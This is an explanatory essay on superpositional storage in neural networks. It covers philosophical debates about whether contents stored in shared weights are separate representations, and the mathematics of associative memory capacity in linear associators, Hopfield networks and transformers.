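# Superpositional storage and whether contents held in the same network weights are separate representations

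## Weights, activations and three ways for stored contents to be separate

Superpositional storage keeps many items of information in one set of connection weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network influence one another. Most neural networks store what they learn this way, so each weight helps store many items and each item depends on many weights. In a filing system, by contrast, each paper takes up its own space. Around 1990, philosophers of mind began to argue over whether items that share weights are still separate representations, or whether the network has only one large state that yields many answers. The question now also matters in practice, because researchers try to find, change and delete single facts in language models, whose weights store a great many facts together.

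### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple processing units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a weight. One unit's influence on another is the sender's activation multiplied by the connection's weight. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a sender with an activation of 1 and a connection weight of 0.02 has an influence of 0.02. The receiving unit adds up its incoming influences and its own constant (the bias), then applies an activation function to the total to get its activation. A step function returns 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Many networks instead use a smooth S-shaped curve, which allows any activation between 0 and 1.

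Three units are enough to compute "and". Let two input units stand for two statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and connect both to one output unit. Give each connection a weight of 0.6, and let the output unit switch on when its total exceeds 1. With both inputs on, the total is 1.2 and the unit switches on; with one input on, the total is 0.6 and it stays off. Lower the threshold to 0.5 and the same weights compute "or". (Changing the bias does the same job as moving the threshold.)

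In larger networks a training procedure sets the weights. An early one, the delta rule, changes each weight by

learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the input unit.

Suppose both weights in the little network start at 0.4, with the threshold at 1. When both inputs are on, the total is 0.8, so the output is 0 when it should be 1. At a learning rate of 0.2, each weight rises by 0.2 to 0.6, and the network computes "and" correctly for all four combinations of inputs. A learning rate of 0.7 would have raised both weights to 1.1, and then either input alone would have switched the output on. Correcting one answer would have made two others wrong, because the same weights produce all three. Training procedures therefore usually make small changes over many passes through the examples.

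Some tasks, such as "either but not both", need hidden units, which sit between input and output. Back-propagation extends error correction to hidden units by working out how much each one contributed to the output error and adjusting the weights leading into it accordingly. As Rogers and McClelland (2014) describe it in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, each weight moves in the direction that reduces the gap between the network's output and the output the trainer wanted.

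### What lasts and what passes

A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next unless training changes them. Each input also produces an activation pattern, the set of values the units take while the network processes that input, and the next input replaces this pattern with a new one. According to Rogers and McClelland, a current percept or thought corresponds to a pattern of activation over many units, while acquired knowledge lies in the weights. On their account, long-term memory therefore contains no copies of past mental states. An experience changes the weights, and remembering it means partly rebuilding the old activation pattern, under the influence of the changes that other experiences have made to the same weights.

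The classical picture of the mind as a digital computer has no such gap between storage and use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that, on this picture, information takes the form of strings of symbols, much like data in computer memory or words on paper. A program that fetches a string from memory gets the same string that was stored, even a year later.

An example from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, shows why the difference between weights and activations matters here. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they probably had not thought of it today. An activation pattern cannot have preserved that belief through the years. The dispute about superpositional storage is chiefly about such lasting states, so showing that two questions produce different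 activation patterns does not settle it without further argument.

Philosophers also distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. *What the hell is a representation anyway* gives the example of a map, where the lines are vehicles and the territory is the content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define a vehicle as the internal symbol, signal or aspect of activity whose function is to carry a content, and the content as the external condition that the vehicle represents. They criticize interpretability researchers for using "feature" to mean both a direction in activation space and a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Their definition fits activations more easily than weights, and some philosophers doubt that weights are vehicles at all.

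That dogs have fur and that cats have paws are two contents, but a single vehicle might carry both, just as a single line on a map can mark both a river and a national border. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, discusses a broader inference from content to vehicle. Classical theorists hold that thoughts with conceptual structure require processes with a matching structure, while connectionists allow that a network without that structure might also support such thoughts. Assuming that the structures must match looks, on its face, like a confusion of vehicle with content.

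### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are much larger networks with a particular layout, the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for building them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its token embedding. A stack of blocks then processes these lists. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give, each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, also known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Every layer reads the current list of numbers at a token's position, computes an update and adds it in. This running sum is the residual stream:

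residual stream at a position = token embedding + all attention updates so far + all MLP updates so far.

After the last block, a final matrix turns the sum at each position into scores for the possible next tokens.

Attention layers move information between positions. In "The capital of France is", for example, attention can bring to the last word something that earlier layers computed at "France". The MLP processes each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. It is built much like the small networks above. One set of weights connects the residual stream to a layer of hidden units, typically four times as many as the stream has numbers, and another set connects the hidden units back to the stream.

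In a transformer, too, the weights persist, while the contents of the residual stream are temporary. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan et al., 2026) adds that a model can also use information in its context window, the text of the current conversation, without changing its weights. If a user writes that her dog is called Biscuit, the model can use the name for the rest of the conversation. But it had to learn during training that dogs have fur, and its weights hold that information for every conversation.

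### One network, two answers

Ramsey and colleagues built a network small enough to examine by hand, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encode an animal and the other eight encode what the statement attributes to it, so "Dogs have fur" is encoded as 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have paws" as 11001100 00110011. They trained the network by back-propagation on sixteen statements, ten true and six false, until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network classifies both "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" as true.

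The coding makes it possible to count how much the two answers share. An input unit at 0 contributes nothing, so each question uses eight active input units and the 32 weights that lead from them to the hidden units. Four of those input units are active for both questions, so both answers use 16 of the 32 weights, along with all four weights leading to the output unit and every bias. The other 16 weights used for "Dogs have fur" are also used for other statements. Half are used for every statement about dogs, and the other half for statements about fleas, legs and fins. The pattern on the hidden units differs from question to question. For "Dogs have fur" it is 21, 75, 73 and 12.

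This network may hold either two representations, one that dogs have fur and one that cats have paws, or a single state that yields both answers. Using the same resources to represent several contents is usually called superposition. Ramsey and colleagues offered the network as an example in which no state or part is specific to any one statement.

### Three readings of "separate"

Whether stored contents are separate depends on which of three senses of "separate" is meant. They have separate parts if each has weights or units of its own. They have separate components if the shared weights are a sum of identifiable terms, one for each content. They have separate roles if one content can be active, changed or removed while the others are not.

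The letters in a filing cabinet are separate in all three ways. Each letter has its own sheet, the cabinet's contents are the sheets taken together, and a clerk can read, change or shred one letter without touching the others.

When a flute and a double bass play through one loudspeaker, the cone has a single position at any instant, the sum of two waves, and no piece of the cone belongs to the flute. The sound has separate components without separate parts. We can identify the components because the instruments produce different frequencies. The sum alone does not determine its terms, since 10 is 7 + 3 and also 6 + 4. Similarly, two flutes holding the same note may be impossible to tell from one louder flute. So anyone who divides a network's weights into terms needs to explain why they chose those terms rather than others. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition.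 They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they accept that different purposes may favour different ones.

Components can be separate without having separate roles. If a mixture of bass and flute is played through equipment that doesn't distort it, a filter can remove the bass without changing the flute. If the same mixture is played through an overdriven amplifier, which flattens the peaks of the wave, removing the bass also changes how the flute sounds. Activation functions are also nonlinear, so the effects of terms that are added together in the weights may not simply add.

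The word-processor example comes from an objection that Ramsey and colleagues report against their own view. A computer may scatter the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses, linked in complicated ways, so that most people couldn't find the sentence even in a full printout of the memory. Someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and leave the rest alone. In this case each sentence has its own parts, though they are dispersed. If the program also compresses the file, a phrase that occurs in twenty sentences may be stored only once. The sentences then share storage, and the file is no longer a sum with one term for each sentence. A user can still delete a single sentence, because the program unpacks the text, removes the sentence and packs the text again. The sentences are separate in role without having separate parts or components, though one might reply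 that it is the program that separates them, rather than the file. A similar doubt arises when a training procedure removes one answer from a network by readjusting all its weights.

Separate roles also involve two demands that need not go together. It must be possible to remove one content without the others, and to use one without the others. A clerk who reads the whole drawer before answering any enquiry can still shred one letter, but never consults one letter alone. According to Ramsey and colleagues, the common-sense view is that beliefs meet both demands. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice can have two reasons for going to the office, to send e-mail and to see her research assistant, and go because of only one of them. Neither case requires a belief that could exist by itself, and Ramsey and colleagues grant that nobody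 could believe anything about the car keys without many other beliefs about cars, keys and refrigerators.

Ordinary explanations of what a network does seem to depend on its stored contents being separate to some degree. If we say that the small network answers yes because it has stored the fact that dogs have fur, we attribute the answer to that item and not to the item about cats' paws. If that distinction makes no sense, we can say only that these weights, given this input, produce a yes.

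Whether stored contents are separate matters in practice when someone wants to correct or delete one of them. For example, someone may want a language model to stop giving out a private address without losing anything else. Salehjahromi and colleagues report that researchers have made lasting, targeted changes to single associations in language models. But a strong effect from changing one component does not show that the fact was stored there, since the component may only be an important step in a process spread over many. According to Salehjahromi and colleagues, as of August 2026 nobody had precisely deleted one association from a language model or a brain without altering related knowledge.

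## Van Gelder's definition of superposition

In the 1980s, proposals about how brains store concepts tended towards one of two extremes. Feldman's *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986) described these as giving each concept its own neuron or making memory fully distributed, like a hologram. In the same year, *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, drew a similar contrast for artificial networks. A local scheme uses one unit for each thing it represents, while a distributed scheme uses a pattern of activity over many units, each of which helps to represent many things.

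Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a local scheme, training changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but not those of the gorilla unit. In a distributed scheme, the patterns for the two apes are similar, so the training also makes the network more likely to answer that gorillas like onions. Hinton and colleagues thought it impossible to point to where a distributed network stores a particular item, because each connection helps to store many items. They also conceded that the two schemes can be hard to tell apart, because a local network also ends up with many active units if activity spreads from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals.

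The philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to define distribution more precisely. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he complained that researchers had found distributed representations in many different places and described them in equally varied ways. He surveyed the uses of the word "distributed" in *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?* (1991), where PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, and returned to the definition in *Defining "Distributed Representation"* (1992).

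### Four senses of "distributed"

Dawson discusses van Gelder's 1991 survey in *Mind Body World* (2013), in a section that LibreTexts reprints as *Local versus Distributed Representations*. The weakest sense of "distributed" in the survey is that a representation is extended, which means only that it uses many units. For example, a network might use eight units to represent dogs and another eight to represent cats. It would still work after losing one unit, but the two representations would share no units.

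In coarse coding, each unit responds to a wide range of circumstances, and the ranges of different units overlap. In a corridor 12 metres long, for example, one unit might switch on when someone is in the first eight metres and another when someone is in the last eight. If only the first is on, the person is in the first four metres; if both are on, the person is in the middle four. Two units that each cover eight metres can therefore locate someone to within a four-metre stretch. The units aren't interchangeable, because without the second, the network can't distinguish the first four metres from the middle four.

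Van Gelder's later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, lists equipotentiality, in which each part of a representation carries information about the whole item. In the simplest case, ten boxes each hold a copy of the same name, and any one copy is enough to recover it. If no other item is stored in the boxes, there is equipotentiality without superposition.

A scheme of Kanerva's, from research on computer memory, stores a person's name, sex and age in the same string of bits. It turns each item into a long string, then combines the three strings into one by taking the majority value at each position. If the three strings are random, each bit of the combined string has a three in four chance of matching the corresponding bit of any one of them. Any thousand bits of the combined string would therefore match the name string in about 750 places, compared with about 500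 by chance. The same thousand bits also carry information about the person's sex and age.

Van Gelder prefers to define distribution as superposition. Two contents are superposed if the same resources represent both. These resources may be units, as when different items are patterns of activity over the same set of units, or weights, as when one set of weights encodes many associations. He had already called superposition the essence of distribution in his dissertation.

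### How much overlap, and of what

Superposition comes in degrees, because two contents may share only some of their resources. The degree also depends on what counts as a resource. In the small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained, the answers to "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws" share 20 of their 36 weights, or 56 per cent. With the biases included, they share 25 of 41 parameters, or 61 per cent. If hidden units are counted instead, the two answers share all four.

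Comparing items two at a time can also mislead. Suppose three items each use four of six units: the first uses units 1 to 4, the second uses 3 to 6, and the third uses 1, 2, 5 and 6. Any two items share only half of their units, and no unit is common to all three. Yet no item has a unit to itself, so no part of any item is stored separately. One of Van Gelder's measures of the degree of superposition is the number of contents a given resource can represent, which is limited in any particular network.

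Whether representations are superposed also depends on the scale considered. Hinton and colleagues expected a brain to use different modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. Two images might then share every unit, while an image and a sentence would share no units.

Training a network also does not guarantee that its contents will overlap heavily. Dawson recounts an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem, determined how local each hidden unit's function was, and then disabled the 16 hidden units one at a time. Disabling more local units caused more severe and specific damage. So one has to examine a network to learn how far its contents are superposed, and the answer can differ from unit to unit.

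### Sharing units and sharing weights

Van Gelder's definition covers both units and weights. Patterns over the same units usually occur at different times, whereas associations stored in the same weights are all present at once. The dissertation describes distributed schemes as ones in which a single point in the space of representations represents many contents at once. This description fits weights well, since one setting of all the weights is a single point.

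A network may also have to hold two patterns at once. Suppose four units represent four words with the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101. Switching on the first two words together gives 1111, but so does switching on the last two, so you can't tell from the blend which pair produced it. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers and colleagues (2014) trained a network to hold several words at once over the same units. It developed units dedicated to single letters and words, and more of them as superposition increased.

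That result is about activations, so it does not show that a network needs separate weights for each item it remembers. Stored items don't all have to be active together. In McClelland and Rumelhart's 1985 model of memory, each event leaves a trace, which is the change it makes to the connection strengths, and the traces of all the events are superimposed in those strengths. A cue can call up one pattern at a time.

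### Dawson's and Haugeland's doubts

Van Gelder thought his definition excluded very many kinds of representation while covering almost all the standard examples of distribution, including those from brain science and optics. Dawson replies that even if the definition is correct, it fails to separate connectionist models from classical ones. Many classical models represent a concept as a set of features. If "dog" is represented as furry, four-legged and barking, and "cat" as furry, four-legged and meowing, the two concepts share the symbols for "furry" and "four-legged", so they are partly superposed. Dawson makes similar points about the weaker senses. Classical theorists think of mental images as spread over an area of cortex, and some classical models of reasoning narrow down an answer by intersecting several broad sets, much as the two units in the corridor do.

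The objection weakens the dissertation's claim that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones, at least if any amount of sharing counts as distribution. (Hinton and colleagues had seen no conflict, and regarded distributed representations as one way to implement schemes such as semantic networks.) It is a weaker objection to describing shared weights as superposed. In the feature lists, the symbol for "furry" means the same thing in both concepts, and each concept also has a symbol that the other lacks. A weight in a trained network, however, need not mean anything by itself, and two associations may use exactly the same weights. Van Gelder could therefore keep his contrast by requiring complete or nearly complete overlap, but the distinction between distributed and symbolic schemes would then be a matter of degree.

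Van Gelder later came to doubt whether distribution should be defined in terms of superposition. In the encyclopedia entry, he describes an approach, used in his 1992 paper among others, that defines distribution by how the represented items correspond to the resources that represent them. He then acknowledges that this approach "may be misguided" and that the essence of distribution may be some other property, citing a suggestion by the philosopher John Haugeland.

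Haugeland held that kinds of representation differ in the structure of what they represent. Roth illustrates this in *Haugeland on Representational Genera* with one of Haugeland's examples. The sentence "The Earth is round" picks out an object and attributes a property to it. A silhouette of the Earth against a bright background represents only a pattern of light and dark from some point of view, not an object or a property. Someone who knows about planets can conclude from the silhouette that the Earth is round, but on Haugeland's view they supply that conclusion from background knowledge.

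If distributed representations are a kind of their own in this sense, a network's weights may not contain sentence-like items such as "dogs have fur". Looking for the part of the weights with that content would be like looking for the part of the silhouette that contains the word "round". But the argument depends on what "content" means. A reader of Roth's post objected that if it means the things a representation refers to, a picture and a sentence can have the same content and present it differently. Haugeland's thesis also does not specify what the special content of distributed representations would be, so it is a reason to doubt van Gelder's definition but not yet a replacement for it.

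### Does the definition assume that the contents can be counted?

The claim that one set of weights represents many contents assumes a way to count contents. Counting looks easy for the network of Ramsey and colleagues, because its trainers had a list of sixteen statements. It is harder for a network with one input, one output and a single weight of 2, which doubles any number it receives. If every correct output counts as a stored content, this single weight holds infinitely many contents in superposition, but it seems more natural to say that the network has stored one rule.

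One could describe the little network that computes "and" as storing either four facts or one function. Van Gelder's definition does not favour either description, because it takes the contents as given and concerns only what represents them. Most trained networks lie somewhere between this network and a list of unrelated facts.

Where superposition is complete, all the contents share one vehicle, so counting vehicles does not give the number of contents. That number has to come from elsewhere, such as the training examples or the questions the network can answer. This does not make the definition circular, because contents can be distinct even when they share a vehicle, as when one line on a map marks both a river and a border. Van Gelder warned in his dissertation against assuming that representations share the properties of their contents. Superposition alone cannot show whether the contents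 are separate representations. If a representation is a vehicle, fully superposed contents belong to one representation. If it is a vehicle together with one of its contents, there are as many representations as contents, but the contents have to be counted first.

### Composition and superposition in Olah's sense

Similar questions arose again when researchers began studying the activations of modern networks. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that the phrase "distributed representations" covers two different strategies, which he calls composition and superposition. He uses examples the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989, in which units represent coloured shapes.

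With four colours and four shapes there are 16 coloured shapes. A local code gives each one its own unit, so it needs 16 units. A compositional code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs eight, and a red circle switches on the "red" and "circle" units. A dense code needs only four units, because four on-off units have 16 possible patterns, one for each coloured shape. Olah calls the dense code maximal superposition.

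The compositional and dense codes both spread an object over several units, but the more freely a code lets features combine, the fewer features it can represent. A set of m on-off units has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the code needs 2^n patterns to tell the combinations apart, so n can't be larger than m. If only one feature occurs at a time, each feature needs one pattern, so the units can represent up to 2^m features. Four units can thus represent four features that combine freely or 16 that never combine.

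Intermediate cases are possible if few features occur together. Ten units have 1,024 patterns. If at most two features are present at once, 44 features have 991 possible combinations, including none, so by this count alone they would fit. Retrieving them is harder, and Olah notes that retrieval from superposition requires a nonlinear step.

Olah's distinction helps with Dawson's objection. The classical feature lists share "furry" between dogs and cats because they are compositional. Van Gelder's definition counts that sharing as superposition, but Olah's usage need not. The distinction also shows how much a count of contents depends on which features one chooses. The local code has 16 features and the compositional code has eight, though both represent the same 16 objects. Olah adds that a simple linear test could detect redness in the local code by checking the units for the four red shapes,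 yet it would be odd to say that this code has a "red" feature. So being able to read a content off a network's activations doesn't prove that the network has a separate representation of it.

In interpretability research, feature superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* emphasizes that this requires more than polysemantic neurons, which are neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Suppose one unit's activation is the sum of two features and another's is their difference. Both units respond to both features, so the features are fully superposed by van Gelder's definition. But this is not feature superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions. Half the sum of the two activations gives exactly the first feature, and half their difference gives exactly the second.

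Storing many associations in one set of weights differs from feature superposition. Feature superposition works best when most features are absent from any one input, because absent features do not interfere. Stored associations stay in the weights even when the network is not using them. They can also share weights even when there are far fewer associations than weights, and even when the activations involve no feature superposition.

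The coloured shapes illustrate this last case if the eight units of the compositional code are connected to one output unit and the network is trained to answer yes or no for each coloured shape. There are eight features and eight units, so nothing is superposed in the interpretability sense. Yet the weight from "red" contributes to the answers for all four red shapes, and the weight from "circle" to those for all four circles. Some sets of answers cannot be stored together. For example, no choice of weights will make the output unit respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles and white circles. Both pairs add up the same four weights, so the totals for the first pair cannot both exceed the threshold if neither total for the second pair does. With the local code's 16 units, each answer would have its own weight, and training could change one answer without affecting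 the rest.

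## Adding associations into one weight matrix, and how many it can hold

The linear associator is the simplest network that stores several items in shared weights. It has no hidden units or thresholds, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace it to work that Kohonen and others published in 1972. One can calculate by hand what each stored item contributes to the weights and to every output.

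An association pairs a key, the vector that cues it, with a value, the vector that the network should return. To store one association, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key and enter the products in a table, with a row for each number in the value and a column for each number in the key. This table is the outer product, written value × keyᵀ (the ᵀ, for "transposed", means that the key lies on its side as a row). To store several associations, add their tables:

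W = value₁ × key₁ᵀ + value₂ × key₂ᵀ + … + valueₙ × keyₙᵀ.

To recall an item, multiply W by its key. Every term in the sum then returns its own value, scaled by the dot product of its own key with the cue (multiply matching entries and add). If all keys have length 1, a key's dot product with itself is 1, so

W × keyⱼ = valueⱼ + the sum, over every other item i, of valueᵢ × (keyᵢ · keyⱼ).

Everything after valueⱼ is crosstalk. It disappears if the keys are all at right angles, because their dot products are then 0.

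### Two facts in four weights

Let the key for dogs be (1, 0) and the key for cats (0.6, 0.8). Let (1, 0) stand for fur and (0, 1) for paws. "Dogs have fur" gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and "Cats have paws" gives one with rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The dog key returns (1, 0.6) from this sum, which is fur plus 0.6 of paws, and the cat key returns (0.6, 1). The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so each key also returns 0.6 of the value stored for the other.

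Another matrix, with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), returns both values exactly. The delta rule converges to this matrix if training keeps repeating both facts. Suppose the network starts with only "Dogs have fur" stored, and each round of training corrects the cat answer and then the dog answer. At a learning rate of 1, the bottom right weight is 0.8 after one round and 1.088 after two. Each round removes 64 per cent of the remaining distance to 1.25.

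The corrected matrix is also a sum with one term for each fact, but the term for "Dogs have fur" multiplies fur by (1, −0.75) instead of the dog key. This vector is at right angles to the cat key and has a dot product of 1 with the dog key. The term for "Cats have paws" uses (0, 1.25), which is at right angles to the dog key and has a dot product of 1 with the cat key. So the dog key retrieves exactly fur, and the cat key retrieves exactly paws. Bollé et al. (1993) give the general form, the pseudo-inverse solution, which works for at most as many patterns as the network has inputs.

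The fact about dogs has its own term in the corrected matrix, but that term can't be computed from the fact alone because it depends on what else the matrix stores. If the cat key had been (0, 1), the dog term would have used (1, 0), with no −0.75 in it.

### The same weights from other facts

The matrix contains no record of the keys used to train it. For example, the matrix that simple addition produced, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), could also be made by adding an association from (1, 0) to (1, 0.6) and another from (0, 1) to (0, 0.8). If the trainer wanted to store those associations, (1, 0.6) is the correct answer to the key (1, 0). Whether that answer contains crosstalk therefore depends on what the trainer wanted the network to store, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

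The corrected matrix has the same ambiguity. It is also the sum of an association from (1, 0) to (1, 0) and one from (0, 1) to (−0.75, 1.25). Any two perpendicular keys of length 1 give another way to divide it, so there are infinitely many ways.

The standard candidate for a mathematically preferred division is the singular value decomposition, which requires the keys to be at right angles to one another, and likewise the values. Only one division of the corrected matrix meets this requirement, apart from changes of sign. Its keys point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), the directions of the sum and the difference of the dog and cat keys, and its values point along the sum and the difference of fur and paws. It has two terms, as it should, but neither is the dog association or the cat association.

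The matrix determines only the minimum number of associations that could have produced it. Adding a hundred associations could have produced the same four weights. In a larger memory with 1,000 numbers in each key and value, a sum of 10,000 associations can also be written as a sum of 1,000 or fewer.

### Changing one answer

Someone who has the keys can do much more. Suppose the trainer now wants the cat key to return (1, 1), for fur and paws together. The corrected matrix returns (0, 1), so the answer needs an extra (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) × (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ would supply it, but would also change the dog answer from (1, 0) to (1.6, 0), because the keys overlap. Adding (1, 0) × (0, 1.25)ᵀ avoids this, since (0, 1.25) is at right angles to the dog key. The new matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1.25). It returns (1, 1) for cats and still returns (1, 0) for dogs. (Rank-one editing of facts in language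 models elaborates on this step.)

Before the change, fur and paws used different output units, so each fact's term filled its own row. Now the top right weight is 0.5, the sum of −0.75 from the dog term and 1.25 from the cat term. The facts no longer have separate parts, but they still have separate components and, as long as only these two keys matter, separate roles.

The edit also changed the answer to the key (0, 1), from (−0.75, 1.25) to (0.5, 1.25). If the trainer had stored a third fact under that key, the edit would have damaged it. In two dimensions, no vector except zero is at right angles to both the dog key and (0, 1), so any change to the cat answer would have changed at least one of the other two. In general, a matrix with d inputs can give at most d keys independent answers. With more than d keys, changing one answer always changes some of the others at least slightly.

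### How crosstalk grows

A memory can hold far more than d associations if small errors in the output don't matter. One way to tolerate these errors is to score each candidate value by its dot product with the output and choose the value with the highest score. A language model scores possible next tokens in much the same way.

Suppose n keys and n values are random vectors with d numbers each and lengths close to 1. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√d in size. When the network recalls one item, each other item changes a wrong candidate's score by the product of two such dot products, or about 1/d. These changes have random signs, so n of them typically add up to about √n/d.

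With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, wrong candidates typically score 0.1 above or below zero, while the right one scores about 1. The highest of 10,000 wrong scores is about 0.43, because the largest of n random scores is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size. So the network picks the right value, even though the crosstalk vector is about three times as long as the value vector.

Barnfield and colleagues proved the exact limit for very large memories. A matrix that ranks the right value first for all n keys almost certainly exists if d² is greater than 2n ln n by a fixed percentage, and almost certainly doesn't if d² is smaller by a fixed percentage. Simple addition is guaranteed to work only when d² exceeds 8n ln n. For d = 1,000, these formulas give about 46,000 associations for the best matrix and 13,000 for simple addition.

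Simple addition would work for a typical key up to the higher limit, but it fails earlier because a few keys happen to have unusually strong competitors. In their proof, Barnfield and colleagues therefore store every association by addition in most of the coordinates, find the keys that fail or nearly fail, and add a correction for each in a small set of reserved coordinates. Most associations have one term in the sum, and the few that needed correction have two.

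Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same limit with methods from statistical physics, and noted that networks of ordinary size hold somewhat more than it predicts. They also described the set of matrices that store a given list. Below the limit, many matrices pointing in different directions store the same list, so the list does not determine the weights, and the weights do not determine the list either. The set narrows as the list grows until, at the limit, nearly all the matrices point the same way.

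Barnfield and colleagues studied lists whose length, n, is a fixed fraction of d². No matrix can recall such a list without mistakes, but the right value can still rank near the top. By their formula, a matrix can keep it in the top 1 per cent for nearly every key as long as n is below about 0.12d², or about 123,000 associations when d is 1,000.

Barnfield and colleagues also worked out how removing one association would change a memory trained in this way. The removed association's value competes with the right answer for every other key, so removing it affects the training objective for all the other associations. Yet the main change in the weights is a single identifiable term, the outer product of the removed value and key, transformed by a matrix that depends on all the other associations. This term is the trained counterpart of the dog term with its −0.75.

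### Hopfield networks and Gardner's limit

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network in which the cue is an incomplete or damaged copy of the item itself. Every unit is either on or off and is connected to every other unit. For each stored pattern, the weight between two units rises by 1 if the pattern has them in the same state and falls by 1 if it has them in different states, so the weights are again a sum with one term for each item. During recall, the units update one at a time, each switching on if its total input is above zero, until no unit changes state.

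If a cue is 60 per cent one key and 40 per cent another, a linear associator returns the two values in the same proportions, but Hopfield's network has thresholds, so it is likely to settle on the stronger one.

In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network recalled 5 random patterns almost perfectly. With 15, about half the patterns led to stable states with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest led to quite different states. He put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for N units. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated it as 0.138N, where about 1.5 per cent of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong. McEliece and colleagues, in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987), showed that the limit falls to N/(2 ln N) if most patterns must be recalled exactly, and to N/(4 ln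 N) if all of them must be.

These figures are for weights set by simple addition. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns the best possible weights could hold. She calculated how much of the space of all weight settings remains as each new pattern rules some settings out. For random patterns with about half the units on, no settings remain beyond 2N patterns.

| Requirement | Limit for N units | Patterns if N = 1,000 |
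|---|---|---|
| Simple addition, every pattern exact | N/(4 ln N) | 36 |
| Simple addition, most patterns exact | N/(2 ln N) | 72 |
| Simple addition, about 1.5 per cent of units wrong | 0.138N | 138 |
| Best possible weights | 2N | 2,000 |

Capacity also depends on the kind of pattern. According to *Robust Exponential Memory in Hopfield Networks*, a network can store nearly N² patterns if most units are off in each. Each of these patterns carries less information.

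Counting a Hopfield network's stable states can overstate how many items it stores. When Hopfield stored 5 patterns in 30 units and started the network at random, about 10 per cent of the runs ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. *Robust Exponential Memory in Hopfield Networks* reports that a network of N units with random weights, in which nothing has been stored, has about 1.22^N stable states, or some 400 million for 100 units.

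Hopfield also tried replacing every weight with its sign, +1 or −1. This discards the size of each weight, so the matrix is no longer the sum of the patterns' individual terms. With 9 patterns stored in 100 units, this network made about as many errors as the ordinary version did with 12. A cue could still recall one pattern without the others, so separate recall does not require the original terms to survive in the weights.

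### Binding pairs into one vector

A matrix needs d² numbers to store its associations. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, use a single vector of d numbers. Plate bound a key to a value by circular convolution, which forms the same products as the outer product and then adds them up in groups. For example, the key (a, b, c) and the value (x, y, z) bind to

(ax + bz + cy, ay + bx + cz, az + by + cx).

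The nine products have been combined into three sums. Adding several such vectors stores several pairs. To retrieve a value, one convolves the total with a rearranged copy of its key, here (a, c, b). The result is a noisy version of the value, even if the memory holds just one pair. Plate therefore added a clean-up memory, a list of all the known vectors, and replaced each noisy result with the closest vector on the list.

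With random vectors, n bound pairs add crosstalk of about √(n/d) to each comparison. A single vector of d numbers can therefore hold a number of pairs roughly proportional to d, while a d × d matrix could hold a number roughly proportional to d². In both cases, capacity is roughly proportional to how many numbers the memory contains.

The clean-up list stores each possible answer separately, which is part of why such a memory returns one distinct item rather than a blend. The list of candidate values does the same for the associator. But the clean-up list only distinguishes the answers from one another, so it may contain separate vectors for Paris and Rome but no information about which is the capital of France.

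### Storing facts in a transformer

Nichani, Lee and Bietti applied this theory to transformers in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). They showed that a matrix built by addition can store a number of associations proportional to its number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. This requires the keys to overlap. If each key switches on a different single input unit, every association has its own column of weights, but the matrix can hold only d associations, one for each input unit.

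An MLP, the feed-forward layer in a transformer block, can hold as many associations for its size as a single weight matrix, and its nonlinear units help suppress crosstalk. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, the units raise the overlap between the cue and each stored key to a power. Cubing, for example, shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves an exact match at 1.

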